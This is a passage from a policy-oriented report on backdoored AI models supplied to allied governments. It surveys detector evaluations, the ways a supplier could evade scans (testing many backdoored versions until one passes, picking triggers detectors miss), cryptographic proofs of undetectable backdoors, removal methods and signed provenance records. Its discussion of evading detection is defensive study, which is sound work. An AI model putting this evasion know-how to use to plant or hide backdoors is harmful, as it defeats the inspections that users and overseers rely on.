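So far, researchers have made all the backdoors to measure how well detectors work. They chose triggers before they knew which detectors would be used, and for the language-model round they kept only backdoors that worked almost every time. A state that wants its backdoor to stay hidden can accept a less reliable one that is harder to find, and it can read the same papers as the ally.

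The supplier can also run the detectors itself before delivery. Suppose it makes several versions of a backdoored model, with different triggers and training settings, and scans each one with Microsoft's method. If the scanner misses 12% of them and the misses are independent, the supplier needs about eight versions on average to find one that passes. With 20 versions, it has a 93% chance of finding at least one. If the backdoor is added by fine-tuning, making these versions would cost very little compared with training the original model. The supplier then delivers a version that passed. The same scan by the ally will come back clean whether or not the supplier is honest, so the probability of a backdoor stays at 5%.

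If the supplier evades the scanner only partly, reducing the detection rate to 10%, the scanner catches five of the 50 backdoored models and misses 45. A clean scan then leaves about a 4.5% probability of a backdoor, hardly less than before the test. If the false-positive rate is really 20%, the scanner flags clean models more often than backdoored ones, so a clean scan slightly increases the probability of a backdoor, to 5.6%.

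Experiments such as Khilar's attacks on the method for reading triggers from weights suggest that this kind of evasion is realistic. A supplier can also choose a backdoor that doesn't produce the sign a detector looks for. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of BEAT, a black-box detector that relies on triggers changing how a model refuses harmful requests. BEAT failed on six models whose backdoors instead changed how they classified text, even though nobody had designed those backdoors specifically to evade it.

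A test can also miss a backdoor if its conditions differ from those the model was trained under. *IDEA* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots. The researchers had trained it on scaled-down screenshots, but in one run they forgot to scale them down. They showed the agent its trigger in 1,000 steps, and the backdoor never worked. An inspector who made the same mistake could have had the right trigger and still cleared the model. The one warning sign was that the agent's success rate on ordinary steps also fell, from about 90% to 60%. A supplier could presumably train a backdoor to depend on some detail of the ally's real system without causing this drop.

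These arguments apply mainly to the supplier. An outsider who poisons web text doesn't control the rest of the training and usually can't scan the finished model before the ally gets it. An insider may be able to, depending on her access. A clean scan is therefore better evidence that no outsider planted a backdoor than that the supplier's own government didn't. This holds even though Microsoft's detection rate may be too high for poison that is rare and entered early in training.

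### Keeping the detectors secret

The ally can keep its choice of detectors secret from the supplier. It can develop some privately, change them between deliveries, and combine several that detect different signs of a backdoor. The supplier then can't scan its versions with the same detectors in advance and has to hide the backdoor from methods it may not know about. This is the best reply to the argument above, and TrojAI provides some evidence on whether combining detectors works.

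In theory, combining detectors helps a lot. If two detectors each miss 12% of backdoors, and their misses are independent, only about 1.4% of backdoors get past both. But an ally that rejects any model flagged by either detector will also reject more clean models. If each detector flags 5% of clean models, again independently, the two together flag almost 10%.

TrojAI's researchers ran two studies of combined detectors, scoring them by cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers "50%" scores 0.693. In the first study, which covered nine rounds, they combined detectors using two standard statistical methods. One of the combinations beat every individual detector in all nine rounds on the models used to build it, but in only five rounds on the holdout models. In the question-answering round, one combination scored 0.701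 on the holdout models, slightly worse than always answering "50%", while the best individual detector scored 0.399.

The individual detectors' answers were strongly correlated, with average correlations between 0.68 and 0.87 across the rounds and data sets, so the detectors often made the same mistakes. Reese and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the poor results, along with overfitting, in which a method learns the quirks of its training examples.

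The second study was more successful. It used random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, and covered two rounds. These are the losses on the holdout models:

| Round | Best single detector | Best forest from one team | Forest from all eligible teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (round 3) | 0.293 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Review classification (round 6) | 0.296 | 0.280 | 0.203 |

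In the image round, a forest with five of the 17 detectors scored 0.149, almost as good as one with all of them. The five came from three teams. In the review round, the first study's combinations scored 0.337 and 0.343, worse than the best single detector, so how an ally combines its detectors can matter as much as which ones it has. An ally would probably gain more from adding a detector with a different approach than from adding several versions of one it already uses.

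Work outside TrojAI also supports using different kinds of detector. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two methods that look for unusual activations did little better than chance at recognising triggered inputs for one backdoor, while a method that doesn't rely on activation patterns recognised them almost perfectly. But two different detectors can miss the same backdoor. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combined two methods and got an AUC of at least 0.996 on poisoned medical images. Both methods failed on a set of everyday photographs with 10% of the training images poisoned, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time.

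None of these backdoors came from an attacker trying to evade a combination of detectors, so the results show only that using varied detectors helps against attackers who don't adapt. Keeping the detectors secret also becomes less effective with use. If the ally rejects a model, the supplier learns that the backdoor was detected, and if the ally reveals the trigger as proof, the supplier learns roughly how it was found. The supplier could also prepare for whole families of detectors without knowing the details of any one, because there are relatively few families and most of the research is public.

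Secret tests may be more useful as a deterrent than as evidence. Suppose they give the ally a 30% chance of catching a backdoor that the supplier has tried hard to hide. A clean result then lowers the probability of a backdoor only from 5% to about 3.6%. But a friendly government might well decide that a 30% chance of being caught sabotaging an ally is too high, and never plant the backdoor. The ally would be safer because a backdoor was less likely in the first place, even though a clean result would still be weak evidence. The risk of being caught would not deter a supplier that expected the alliance to end soon anyway.

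An ally with the weights can also measure how well its detectors work on the model it received, instead of relying on rates from other models. One team would plant backdoors in some copies and give others harmless fine-tuning. A second team would then run the detectors without knowing which copies had backdoors, much as NIST did. If the detectors caught all of 30 planted backdoors, their miss rate for backdoors of that kind would probably be below 10%. The test would be somewhat too easy, because all the copies come from the same model, and Reese and colleagues found that a shared origin makes detection much simpler. It would also cover only the backdoors the ally's own team knows how to build.

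## Backdoors that cannot be found, and removal without detection

Researchers may close some of the gaps in today's detectors, but they can't close all of them. Cryptographers have proved that no practical detector, including any not yet invented, can find certain backdoors. The main proofs are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). They cover only some kinds of model and inspection, so an ally needs to know their exact conditions before it decides how much to rely on an inspection.

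### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of training a classifier that answers yes or no. An honest supplier uses a procedure called Train, while a dishonest one uses Backdoor, which produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that the model reverses its answer.

An inspector receives one model and has to decide which procedure produced it. Her test, A, can be any calculation that ends by flagging the model or passing it. The test's advantage measures how well it separates the two cases:

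advantage(A) = | P(A flags a model from Backdoor) − P(A flags a model from Train) |

A detector that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85, while one that flags models by coin toss has an advantage of 0.

The two procedures are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which a supplier can raise to hide the backdoor better, for example by using a longer key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. A slightly longer key therefore adds little work for the supplier but can make the backdoor much harder for the inspector to detect.

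A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that can only query the model can distinguish it from a clean one. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even with a complete description of the model.

### The two theorems

By the black-box theorem, if strongly unforgeable digital signatures exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. "Non-replicable" means that seeing many triggered inputs does not help someone make a new one.

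Digital signatures are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the private key. If a backdoor's trigger has the same property, an inspector won't find it by testing inputs, however many she tries. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even an inspector who can read the weights has no efficient way to find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. She may still be able to see that the model contains a hidden mechanism, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

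The white-box theorem does promise this, but for a much narrower class of models. It concerns random Fourier features, a method far simpler than the ones behind language models. The model passes its input through one layer of randomly chosen cosine waves, which nobody trains, and then takes a weighted sum of the results. Training sets only the weights in that sum. For inputs made up of d numbers, the theorem makes three assumptions:

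- No efficient quantum algorithm solves both of two standard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.
- The settings for the model's accuracy and confidence are polynomially related to d.
- The trained sum never puts a valid input too close to the boundary between the two answers.

Then, for any data distribution and any constant c, there is a white-box undetectable backdoor whose trigger changes at most d^(1/c) of the d numbers, by a total distance of 2d^(1/(2c)). For example, if d is 10,000, the trigger changes at most 100 numbers when c is 2 and at most ten when c is 4.

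Even an inspector who sees the weights, the training data and the random numbers the supplier used can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The supplier cheats only in how it picks those random numbers, so a scheme that checks training by repeating it with the same numbers would not detect the backdoor.

With this backdoor, unlike the black-box one, anyone who sees a triggered input next to its original can work out the key and trigger the backdoor on any other input. An ally that stored its inputs might uncover the backdoor after the first attack, if it could also obtain the unaltered original.

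### Testing the premises

Put as an argument, the theorems need four premises:

1. Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.
2. The model belongs to a class for which somebody has proved that such a backdoor exists.
3. The inspector can run only efficient tests.
4. She judges the model by itself, and she must not reject honest models of the same kind.

It follows that no test she can run will do noticeably better than guessing.

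Both theorems assume that certain problems are hard to solve, and that assumption is difficult to dispute. The black-box theorem needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography needs them too. The white-box theorem relies on the hardness of lattice problems, as does some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, but an ally that doubts they are should also doubt the security of its encrypted communications and of the signatures on its model files.

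The limit on computing power is realistic as well, since an inspector with unlimited computing power could try every possible key. However, the theorems describe what happens as n grows and give no figure for a particular model. A careless supplier might choose an n so small that a well-equipped intelligence agency could find the backdoor.

An ally can much more easily avoid the premise about how the model is judged, because the theorems don't apply to evidence from outside the model, such as a training log, an engineer's testimony or a recording of the trigger in use. A ministry can also choose to reject every model of an unusual kind. A detector that did this would fail the formal definition because it would also reject models without backdoors.

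### Larger models

Most later research has focused on the remaining premise, about the class of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general, provided the supplier obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing at a similar speed but nobody can understand how. The theorem requires a demanding version, indistinguishability obfuscation, in which no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two programs that behave identically.

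If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions both exist, a supplier can train a network in any way, obfuscate it, and include a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also need a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. The trigger could then be hidden in a paragraph that reads normally.

They call their constructions purely theoretical, and indistinguishability obfuscation is still too slow to use on real models. The theorem also compares an obfuscated backdoored model with an obfuscated honest one, so an ally can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models. This could become a point of negotiation, because obfuscation would let a supplier hand over a working model without revealing how it works. An ally that accepted an obfuscated model would have the file but should assume that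 it had little more than black-box access.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) describes a backdoor attack on the kinds of image classifiers people use in practice, including vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. The attack makes a small change to the weights and hides it under random noise. The paper proves that distinguishing the result from a backdoor-free model with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the statistical problem of detecting whether random data contain a faint pattern confined to a few of their many dimensions.

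On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the type of classifier. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of classifier and data.

This guarantee is weaker than the 2022 definition, which requires the inspector's advantage to become negligible. Here the advantage only shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. The backdoored classifiers were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and an ally that knew the original accuracy would notice the larger losses. If the ally had the original weights, it could subtract them and see that somebody had added noise. The theorem implies that it still couldn't find the backdoor in the noise, but it could ask why the noise was there and refuse the model if the answer was poor.

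*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 2022 white-box backdoor can be built without specialist cryptographic tools. The team, which included a researcher from a laboratory of the US National Security Agency, used free numerical software that any science student might use. Their statistical tests found no difference between the weights or outputs of backdoored and clean models. Passing a set of tests is much weaker than being undetectable by any test, and for that stronger claim the team still relies on the original proof. They implemented the backdoor only for random Fourier features, so their work makes the threat easier to carry out but doesn't extend it to other models.

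| Result | Models covered | Inspector's access | Assumption | Honest model used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist | The same model without the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard | An honest run of the same method |
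| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks obfuscated after training | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | An honest network, also obfuscated |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard | The original with noise added |

### How far this reaches a language model

Under arrangement C, the ally can only send questions. Asking more of them can reduce the chance of missing an ordinary backdoor, but the black-box theorem implies that they can't rule out a cryptographic one. The theorem is stated for models that output a yes, a no or a number, however they are trained, and nothing suggests that language models are safer.

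Under arrangements A and B, where the ally has the weights, no theorem shows that a backdoor can be undetectable in a large language model that the supplier trained in the ordinary way and delivered without obfuscation. The proof for random Fourier features works because nobody trains the random layer, so the distribution of clean weights is known. A language model's weights result from months of training and follow no known distribution, so there is no known baseline against which to compare backdoored weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in a network's random starting weights could survive the training that normally follows.

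White-box inspection can still miss a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* proves that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient method can defend every program of reasonable size, even when the defender can read the program and is given the suspicious input. A method that works on language models would have to rely on a property specific to them, such as the way training shapes their weights.

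The theorems concern a supplier, or an insider who can alter the weights directly. They have little bearing on outsiders who poison web text. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoning generally leaves traces, since existing statistical methods can often detect them.

### Blurring the input

An ally that can't find a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. The simplest way is to blur the input. Instead of asking the model h about an input x, the ally adds random noise to x many times and averages the answers. If σ is the amount of noise, d the number of values in the input and h̃ the averaged model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove two things about a model whose answers lie between −1 and 1:

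|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) × distance between x and y

error of h̃ ≤ error of h + 2Lσ√d

The first line means that a small change to the input can't change the averaged answer much, whatever the supplier has done to the model. The second line limits the loss of accuracy if inputs are spread evenly over some region and the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance. Doubling the noise protects against triggers twice as large, but it also doubles the possible loss.

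A supplier that knows how much noise the ally adds can use a larger trigger or design one that survives the noise. It can also make the model answer wrongly on every input near the one it cares about. If a backdoored model clears one particular ship whatever the photograph looks like, averaging its answers over slightly altered photographs of that ship still gives the wrong answer. For text, the ally could do something equivalent by rewording each question several times and taking the most common answer. This might defeat a backdoor triggered by a password, but not one triggered by a topic.

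### Cleaning without finding anything

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by querying the model on inputs far from the one that matters. It compares the method to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u. She then has it add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If she repeats this 101 times with fresh random numbers and takes the majority answer, it will be wrong only about 1% of the time, and she never has to look for the faulty inputs. An attacker who corrupted one particular sum would gain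 little, because she rarely has the program compute that sum directly.

The formal guarantee starts with the defender choosing a source of clean models that depends only on the real task, not on the model she received. A cleaning method is secure if its output is almost the same as a model from that source, whichever sufficiently accurate model the supplier delivered. The supplier's choices then have almost no effect on the answers the defender uses. The guarantee covers every kind of backdoor, including cryptographically undetectable ones, and the defender doesn't need to see the weights.

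Two conditions must hold. The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the ally can check on a modest number of random examples, and the task must have a suitable mathematical structure. The second condition is the only security assumption, and it is about the task rather than the supplier.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2024 that three families of task qualify, provided that inputs are spread evenly over their range:

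- In one family, the correct answer is close to a yes-or-no function built from a limited number of strong patterns. This includes shallow decision trees. The ally gets a complete clean model, in some cases for less than it would cost to train one.
- In another, the answer is close to a weighted sum of n input values. The ally asks about random points that lie on a line with the input it cares about, extends the line to that input, and takes the median of many attempts. It needs no training examples, but errors can grow by a factor of 20n. With 100 input values, the supplied model must usually be accurate to 1/2,000 of a unit for the cleaned answer to be accurate to one unit.
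- The last family replaces the weighted sum with a polynomial of degree k, and the errors can then grow by a factor of roughly (nk²)^k. For 100 values and degree 3 that is about 700 million.

An improved method for weighted sums assumes that the noise in the real data is harmless. Errors then grow more slowly, and the supplier can't bias the average answer.

No method of this kind can work for every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the ally learns no more from querying the supplied model on chosen inputs than from a random set of correct examples, so cleaning the model takes about as much work as training a new one. To clean a language model this way, an ally would need to turn one question into several random ones whose answers together give the answer to the first. This is easy for sums, but nobody knows how to do it for "is this convoy military?" or "summarise these intercepts".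 Goldwasser and colleagues call their 2024 results preliminary and leave open whether common real-world tasks have the structure these methods need.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A less ambitious defence leaves the backdoor in place and tries to recognise incoming inputs that contain the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* shows when this is possible, though only for a trigger picked at random rather than by the supplier. The defender collects a limited number of the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, trains a new predictor on them, and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the model. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs will seldom appear in a small sample.

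Her chance of being right depends on two quantities. One is ε, the share of inputs on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The other is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this class can label in every possible combination, which measures how flexible the class is. With unlimited computing power, the best she can achieve is:

confidence = max(1/2, 1 − constant × VC dimension × ε)

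If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the method in the proof is right at least 98.5% of the time. Large neural networks usually have a VC dimension at least as large as their number of weights. With a VC dimension of eight billion, the method is guaranteed to be right at least 90% of the time only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in a trillion. A backdoor triggered by a long random password would easily meet that condition, but the general method would take impossibly long to run.

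A fast defence exists for any class of model that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. This is of limited use, because an ally that could easily learn to copy the supplier's model would have little need for the supplier. Decision trees are more promising. A narrow backdoor in a tree needs a branch that few inputs reach, so the defender only has to check how deep each input goes, which takes no longer than running the tree once. This suggests that some defences can work by examining a model's structure, without relearning what it does, but nobody has found an equivalent for language models.

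### Removal in practice

Engineers also have cruder methods that work on real models but come without proofs. The most common is to fine-tune the model further on data the ally trusts. Fine-tuning changes only the weights that affect the model's answers on that data, so it may not change a part of the model that acts only when the trigger is present. Goldwasser and colleagues found in 2022 that most natural versions of their black-box backdoor survive fine-tuning for this reason. They also proved that a supplier can rewrite any network, with a modest increase in size, so that the standard training method never changes it. An ally would probably notice this, because its fine-tuning would have no effect.

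In most real networks, the weights that carry a backdoor also affect other behavior, so fine-tuning can damage the backdoor by accident, but the results are hard to predict. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored image classifiers, the trigger became less effective only in some cases, and they advise against depending on fine-tuning alone. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* could survive standard safety training, whereas Huang and colleagues removed nearly all of theirs by planting a second backdoor and training it away.

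Pruning deletes units that are rarely active on clean inputs, in the hope that only the backdoor uses them. It can greatly reduce the model's performance, as it did in TrojAI. A supplier can also place the backdoor in units that the model needs for ordinary tasks, so that deleting them ruins the model.

Targeted latent adversarial training works on the model's activations instead of its text input. The defender names a behaviour she fears, such as writing insecure code. During training, an automatic search alters the activations to push the model towards that behaviour, and she trains the model to behave well anyway. She doesn't need to know the trigger, because the search tries to imitate its effect inside the model. But she has to name the right behaviour, and she can't be sure that the search ever produces the activations that the real trigger would.

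It is hard to prove that any of these methods has removed a supplier's backdoor. If the ally plants its own backdoors and removes them, that shows only that the treatment works on backdoors like those. The ally can't test the supplier's trigger because it doesn't know it, and the black-box theorem shows that for some backdoors, no amount of querying the treated model can establish whether they are gone. The 2024 cleaning methods of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem because their proof covers every possible backdoor, so the ally doesn't need to test whether the cleaning worked.

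Distillation comes closest to that in practice. The ally trains a new model, the student, to imitate the supplied model's answers to ordinary questions. The student starts from random weights or from a model the ally already trusts, so it inherits only what appears in those answers.

The black-box theorem helps the ally here. If no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, then the ally's questions won't include one either. The student therefore trains on the same answers a clean model would have given, and it can't learn the backdoor from them. The supplier could instead choose a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a place name. That backdoor may pass to the student, but it is also easier to find by testing.

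Distillation doesn't remove a bias or a secret loyalty that affects ordinary answers, because the student model learns from those answers. It also needs a lot of computing power, and the student is usually less capable than the original. For a frontier model, that could mean losing much of what the ally wanted. The supplier would also have to agree, and it might refuse because an ally that can copy a model's abilities into its own model has less reason to pay for the next version.

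## Signed weights and records of origin

An ally that has inspected or cleaned a model still has to make sure it runs the same file. Somebody could swap the file on the supplier's server, on the way to the ally, or on the ally's own disks. Hashes and digital signatures can detect a swap at little expense, and software companies have used them for decades. They help under arrangements A and B, where the ally has a file to check, but not under arrangement C, where it receives only the model's answers.

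### One delivery, step by step

A large model usually arrives as many files, including the weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. An attacker could change the model's behaviour by altering any of them, so the supplier should sign the whole set. The main standard for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that lists every model file with its hash and carries one signature over the whole list. The signature file is separate from the model, so signing doesn't change the weights.

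A delivery between two defence ministries would go like this:

1. The supplier calculates the hash of every file and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with its private key.
3. It enters the signature in a transparency log, a record that people can add to but can't secretly edit, and gets back a proof of the entry.
4. It sends the ally the model, the list, the signature and the proof.
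5. The ally recalculates every hash, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature and the proof.

Hashing a 14-gigabyte model at half a gigabyte per second takes about half a minute. At the same speed, a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights takes a little over an hour.

The log is a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash is left. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had saved an earlier root could show that the log no longer matches it. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes only 20 hashes.

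The ally also has to know that the public key belongs to the supplier. Two ministries can exchange keys in person. Sigstore, the open-source project behind the signing tool, recommends a method without long-lived keys, which its paper *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes. The signer logs in through an identity service and gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The log entry lets others check the signature after the certificate expires. With this method, the ally also has to trust the identity service, so governments may prefer their own keys, which OMS also allows.

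### A changed bit and a stolen key

If even one bit of a file changes, the file's hash no longer matches the list and the ally rejects the delivery. The ally can't tell from the mismatch whether an attacker or a faulty disk caused it, but can ask for another copy. An attacker who also changes the list to match invalidates its signature.

A thief with the supplier's private key can alter the weights, make a new list and sign it, and the ally's check will still succeed. If the ally rejects any signature that isn't in the log, the thief has to add an entry, and a supplier that monitors the log will see a release it never made. The log makes the release visible but doesn't prevent it, although Sigstore presents this as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. The ally may have deployed the model by the time somebody notices, so before deployment it should ask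 the supplier to confirm the hash over a separate channel.

Short-lived certificates leave no permanent key to steal. A thief who takes over an authorised engineer's account could still obtain one.

### Compressing the model after the check

An ally may need to change a model after checking it. A common change is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Using about four bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks a 14-gigabyte model to roughly four gigabytes and lets it run on cheaper machines. Compiling a model for a particular chip can also rewrite the file. The new file has a different hash, which isn't on the supplier's signed list.

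The ally could repeat the compression and see whether it gets the same file. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether the published information makes this possible for 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. None included a full record of the software environment the publisher had used, which can affect the result. In 148 cases, that record was the only thing missing.

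They then tried to reproduce two compressed files for each of four models whose publisher had disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then worked out two undisclosed settings: how the compiler rounds certain calculations, and how precisely the publisher had stored each part of the model. With these settings, seven files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor and five on another.

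The publisher had also guided the compression with statistics from running the model on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recalculated the statistics for one model from the same text, tiny differences in them changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 weight tables. A supplier that wants others to be able to repeat its compression therefore has to provide the statistics and include their hash in the signed record.

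An ally shouldn't accept a near match. In Liu and Tsai's tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could hide small changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or about three million, within the normal variation between machines. By comparison, Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors by editing a few neurons. A more targeted edit in Liu and Tsai's tests escaped the statistical check altogether. A single compiler setting removed the variation between the two kinds of machine Liu and Tsai compared, with no measurable loss of quality.

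If a contractor compresses the model, the contractor's signature shows only that the compressed file came from them, and a dishonest contractor can sign a backdoored file. An ally can avoid this risk by compressing the model on its own machines, signing the result and recording which of the supplier's files it came from.

Even honest compression can activate a backdoor. In the *Mind the Gap* attack, which Liu and Tsai's method doesn't cover, the attacker designs the full-precision weights so that the harmful behaviour appears only after compression. Repeating the compression reproduces the backdoor exactly, so the ally should run its detectors on the compressed file it will deploy as well as on the one the supplier signed.

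### From the file to its history

A signed list of files covers only the end of a model's development. To cover the earlier steps, the supplier can sign a statement for each one that gives the hashes of what went in and what came out. A widely used format is the in-toto statement, named after an open-source project for securing software supply chains. It contains a list of files with their hashes, as *Sentry* (2025) describes, and a claim about them, such as "this training run produced these weights". A simple chain might have four statements:

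| Step | Inputs named by hash | Output named by hash | What a valid statement could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Source archives, filtering code | Training data | Poison already in the sources |
| Training | Training data, code, settings | Base model | Extra data that nobody recorded |
| Fine-tuning | Base model, fine-tuning data | Finished model | Examples chosen to plant a backdoor |
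| Release | Finished model, tokenizer, configuration | Signed list of files | Anything wrong in the earlier steps |

Each statement also includes the hashes of the statements before it, which makes the history hard to rewrite. If somebody replaces the fine-tuning data after the model's release, the new data won't match the hash in the fine-tuning statement. If they edit that statement to match, its own hash changes and no longer matches the one in the release statement.

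*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system, built at Intel, that produces such a chain automatically. A program running beside the training software hashes every input and output, then sends signed records to a transparency log. The training runs inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor, and a key generated there signs the records. The system added less than 8% overhead to training, but the tests only fine-tuned small models, such as BERT, a language model from 2018. The paper also notes that in-toto lets a customer specify in advance who may carry out each step and in what order. An ally could use this to reject a model that an unapproved contractor had fine-tuned.

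It matters who writes the records, and the levels in SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, reflect this. The first level in SLSA's *Build* requires a record of how the software was built, which mainly helps to catch mistakes. At the second, the build platform writes and signs the record, which protects against tampering afterwards. The third requires a hardened platform and addresses tampering during the build. For a model, the third level would make it much harder for one engineer to alter the training and then describe it falsely, but it would not help if the platform's owner were dishonest.

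A chain can show that somebody altered a record, but a record that was false from the start will still have valid hashes and signatures. Suppose a supplier trains a model on its declared data plus 250 poisoned documents and leaves those documents out of the record. The hash of the finished weights would not reveal the omission. To detect it, the ally would have to repeat the training or get some proof of how it was done. Spoczynski and colleagues include producers who misdeclare what went into a model among the threats to their system. They rely on thorough automatic tracking to expose such producers, which requires the producer to run all its training inside the system.

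Even so, hashes let a supplier commit to a fixed record without revealing its contents. Under arrangement B, the supplier can give the ally a hash of its training data and keep the data itself. If a dispute later leads the supplier to open its archive, inspectors can use the hash to check that they are seeing the data it recorded at the time, rather than a version it has since cleaned.

### Bills of materials

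A bill of materials lists what a product contains. Software companies already make these lists so that customers can quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, adds models and data sets to the list.

On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *SBOM for AI*, which describes about 50 items that a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI should include. The cybersecurity agencies of all seven members produced it with the European Commission. The most useful items for an ally are the model's hash, the earlier models it came from, the training methods, the hash and origin of each data set, and the SBOM author's signature. The author doesn't have to be the supplier, so an ally with enough access could commission its own SBOM. The items are not mandatory, and the working group acknowledges that an SBOM isn't sufficient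 on its own.

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that there is still no broad agreement on what an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) must contain. Many of the largest developers treat their training data and the ancestry of their models as trade secrets, so the entries most relevant to backdoors will often be empty for the models that allies most want. Friedman and Leiserson recommend marking each gap as a known unknown, which would at least show an ally where it is relying on trust.

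An AIBOM can also be wrong. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for these documents, describe a model's ancestry but provide no cryptographic way to verify it, according to Sharif, who has drafted a proposed internet standard to provide one. A signature on the document shows who wrote it, but to check an entry, the ally needs the matching hash and signed statement from the chain.

### What eight agencies recommend

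The Australian Signals Directorate first published its guidance on AI supply chains alone, then revised it in March 2026 with seven partners. The partners were the NSA, South Korea's intelligence service and the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore, so all of the Five Eyes countries have signed it. The full text is in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ). The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the changes, also titled *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), shows that the revision added advice on quarantining outside data and testing how models perform.

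Unlike the ministers who met in Sydney in August, the agencies discuss backdoors directly. They recommend that organisations:

- require an AIBOM or equivalent document from the supplier
- check models with hashes and digital signatures
- keep a registry of the versions they have verified, tested and approved, and test each new version before use
- choose file formats that contain only weights, because some other formats can run malicious code when somebody opens them
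- use reproducible builds, in which the developer releases a model's components and instructions so that users can build it themselves and compare checksums

The agencies warn that checking a hash or signature "only verifies integrity against the source" and doesn't cover changes made before publication. They also recommend pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt anything malicious hidden in it, which changes the hash. An ally that follows both pieces of advice has to check the signature before modifying the model, then retest the model and register it as a new version.

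For models that run on someone else's servers, the agencies suggest contracts that grant audit rights and set continuity requirements. After the access order of June 2026, an ally under arrangement C would want both, although a contract with a company can't bind the company's government. The agencies also advise organisations to use trusted and reputable providers, which is sensible for a company choosing among vendors but doesn't help an ally find out whether its provider deserves that trust. The guidance is written for organisations and sets no duties between the governments behind it.

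### Who signs models now

Some sites that distribute models have begun signing them. NVIDIA uses OMS to sign every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. Google's Kaggle has tried signing models automatically when people upload them, according to OpenSSF. A signature made at upload can't show what happened to the file before then. The software is also at an early stage of development. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still labelled "alpha".

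Records of a model's history are less common than signatures, and military buyers have struggled to get them. In 2024 the US Army dropped a plan to make contractors submit AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) after the industry objected. According to Breaking Defense, it decided to request a short summary instead, which an official compared to a baseball card.

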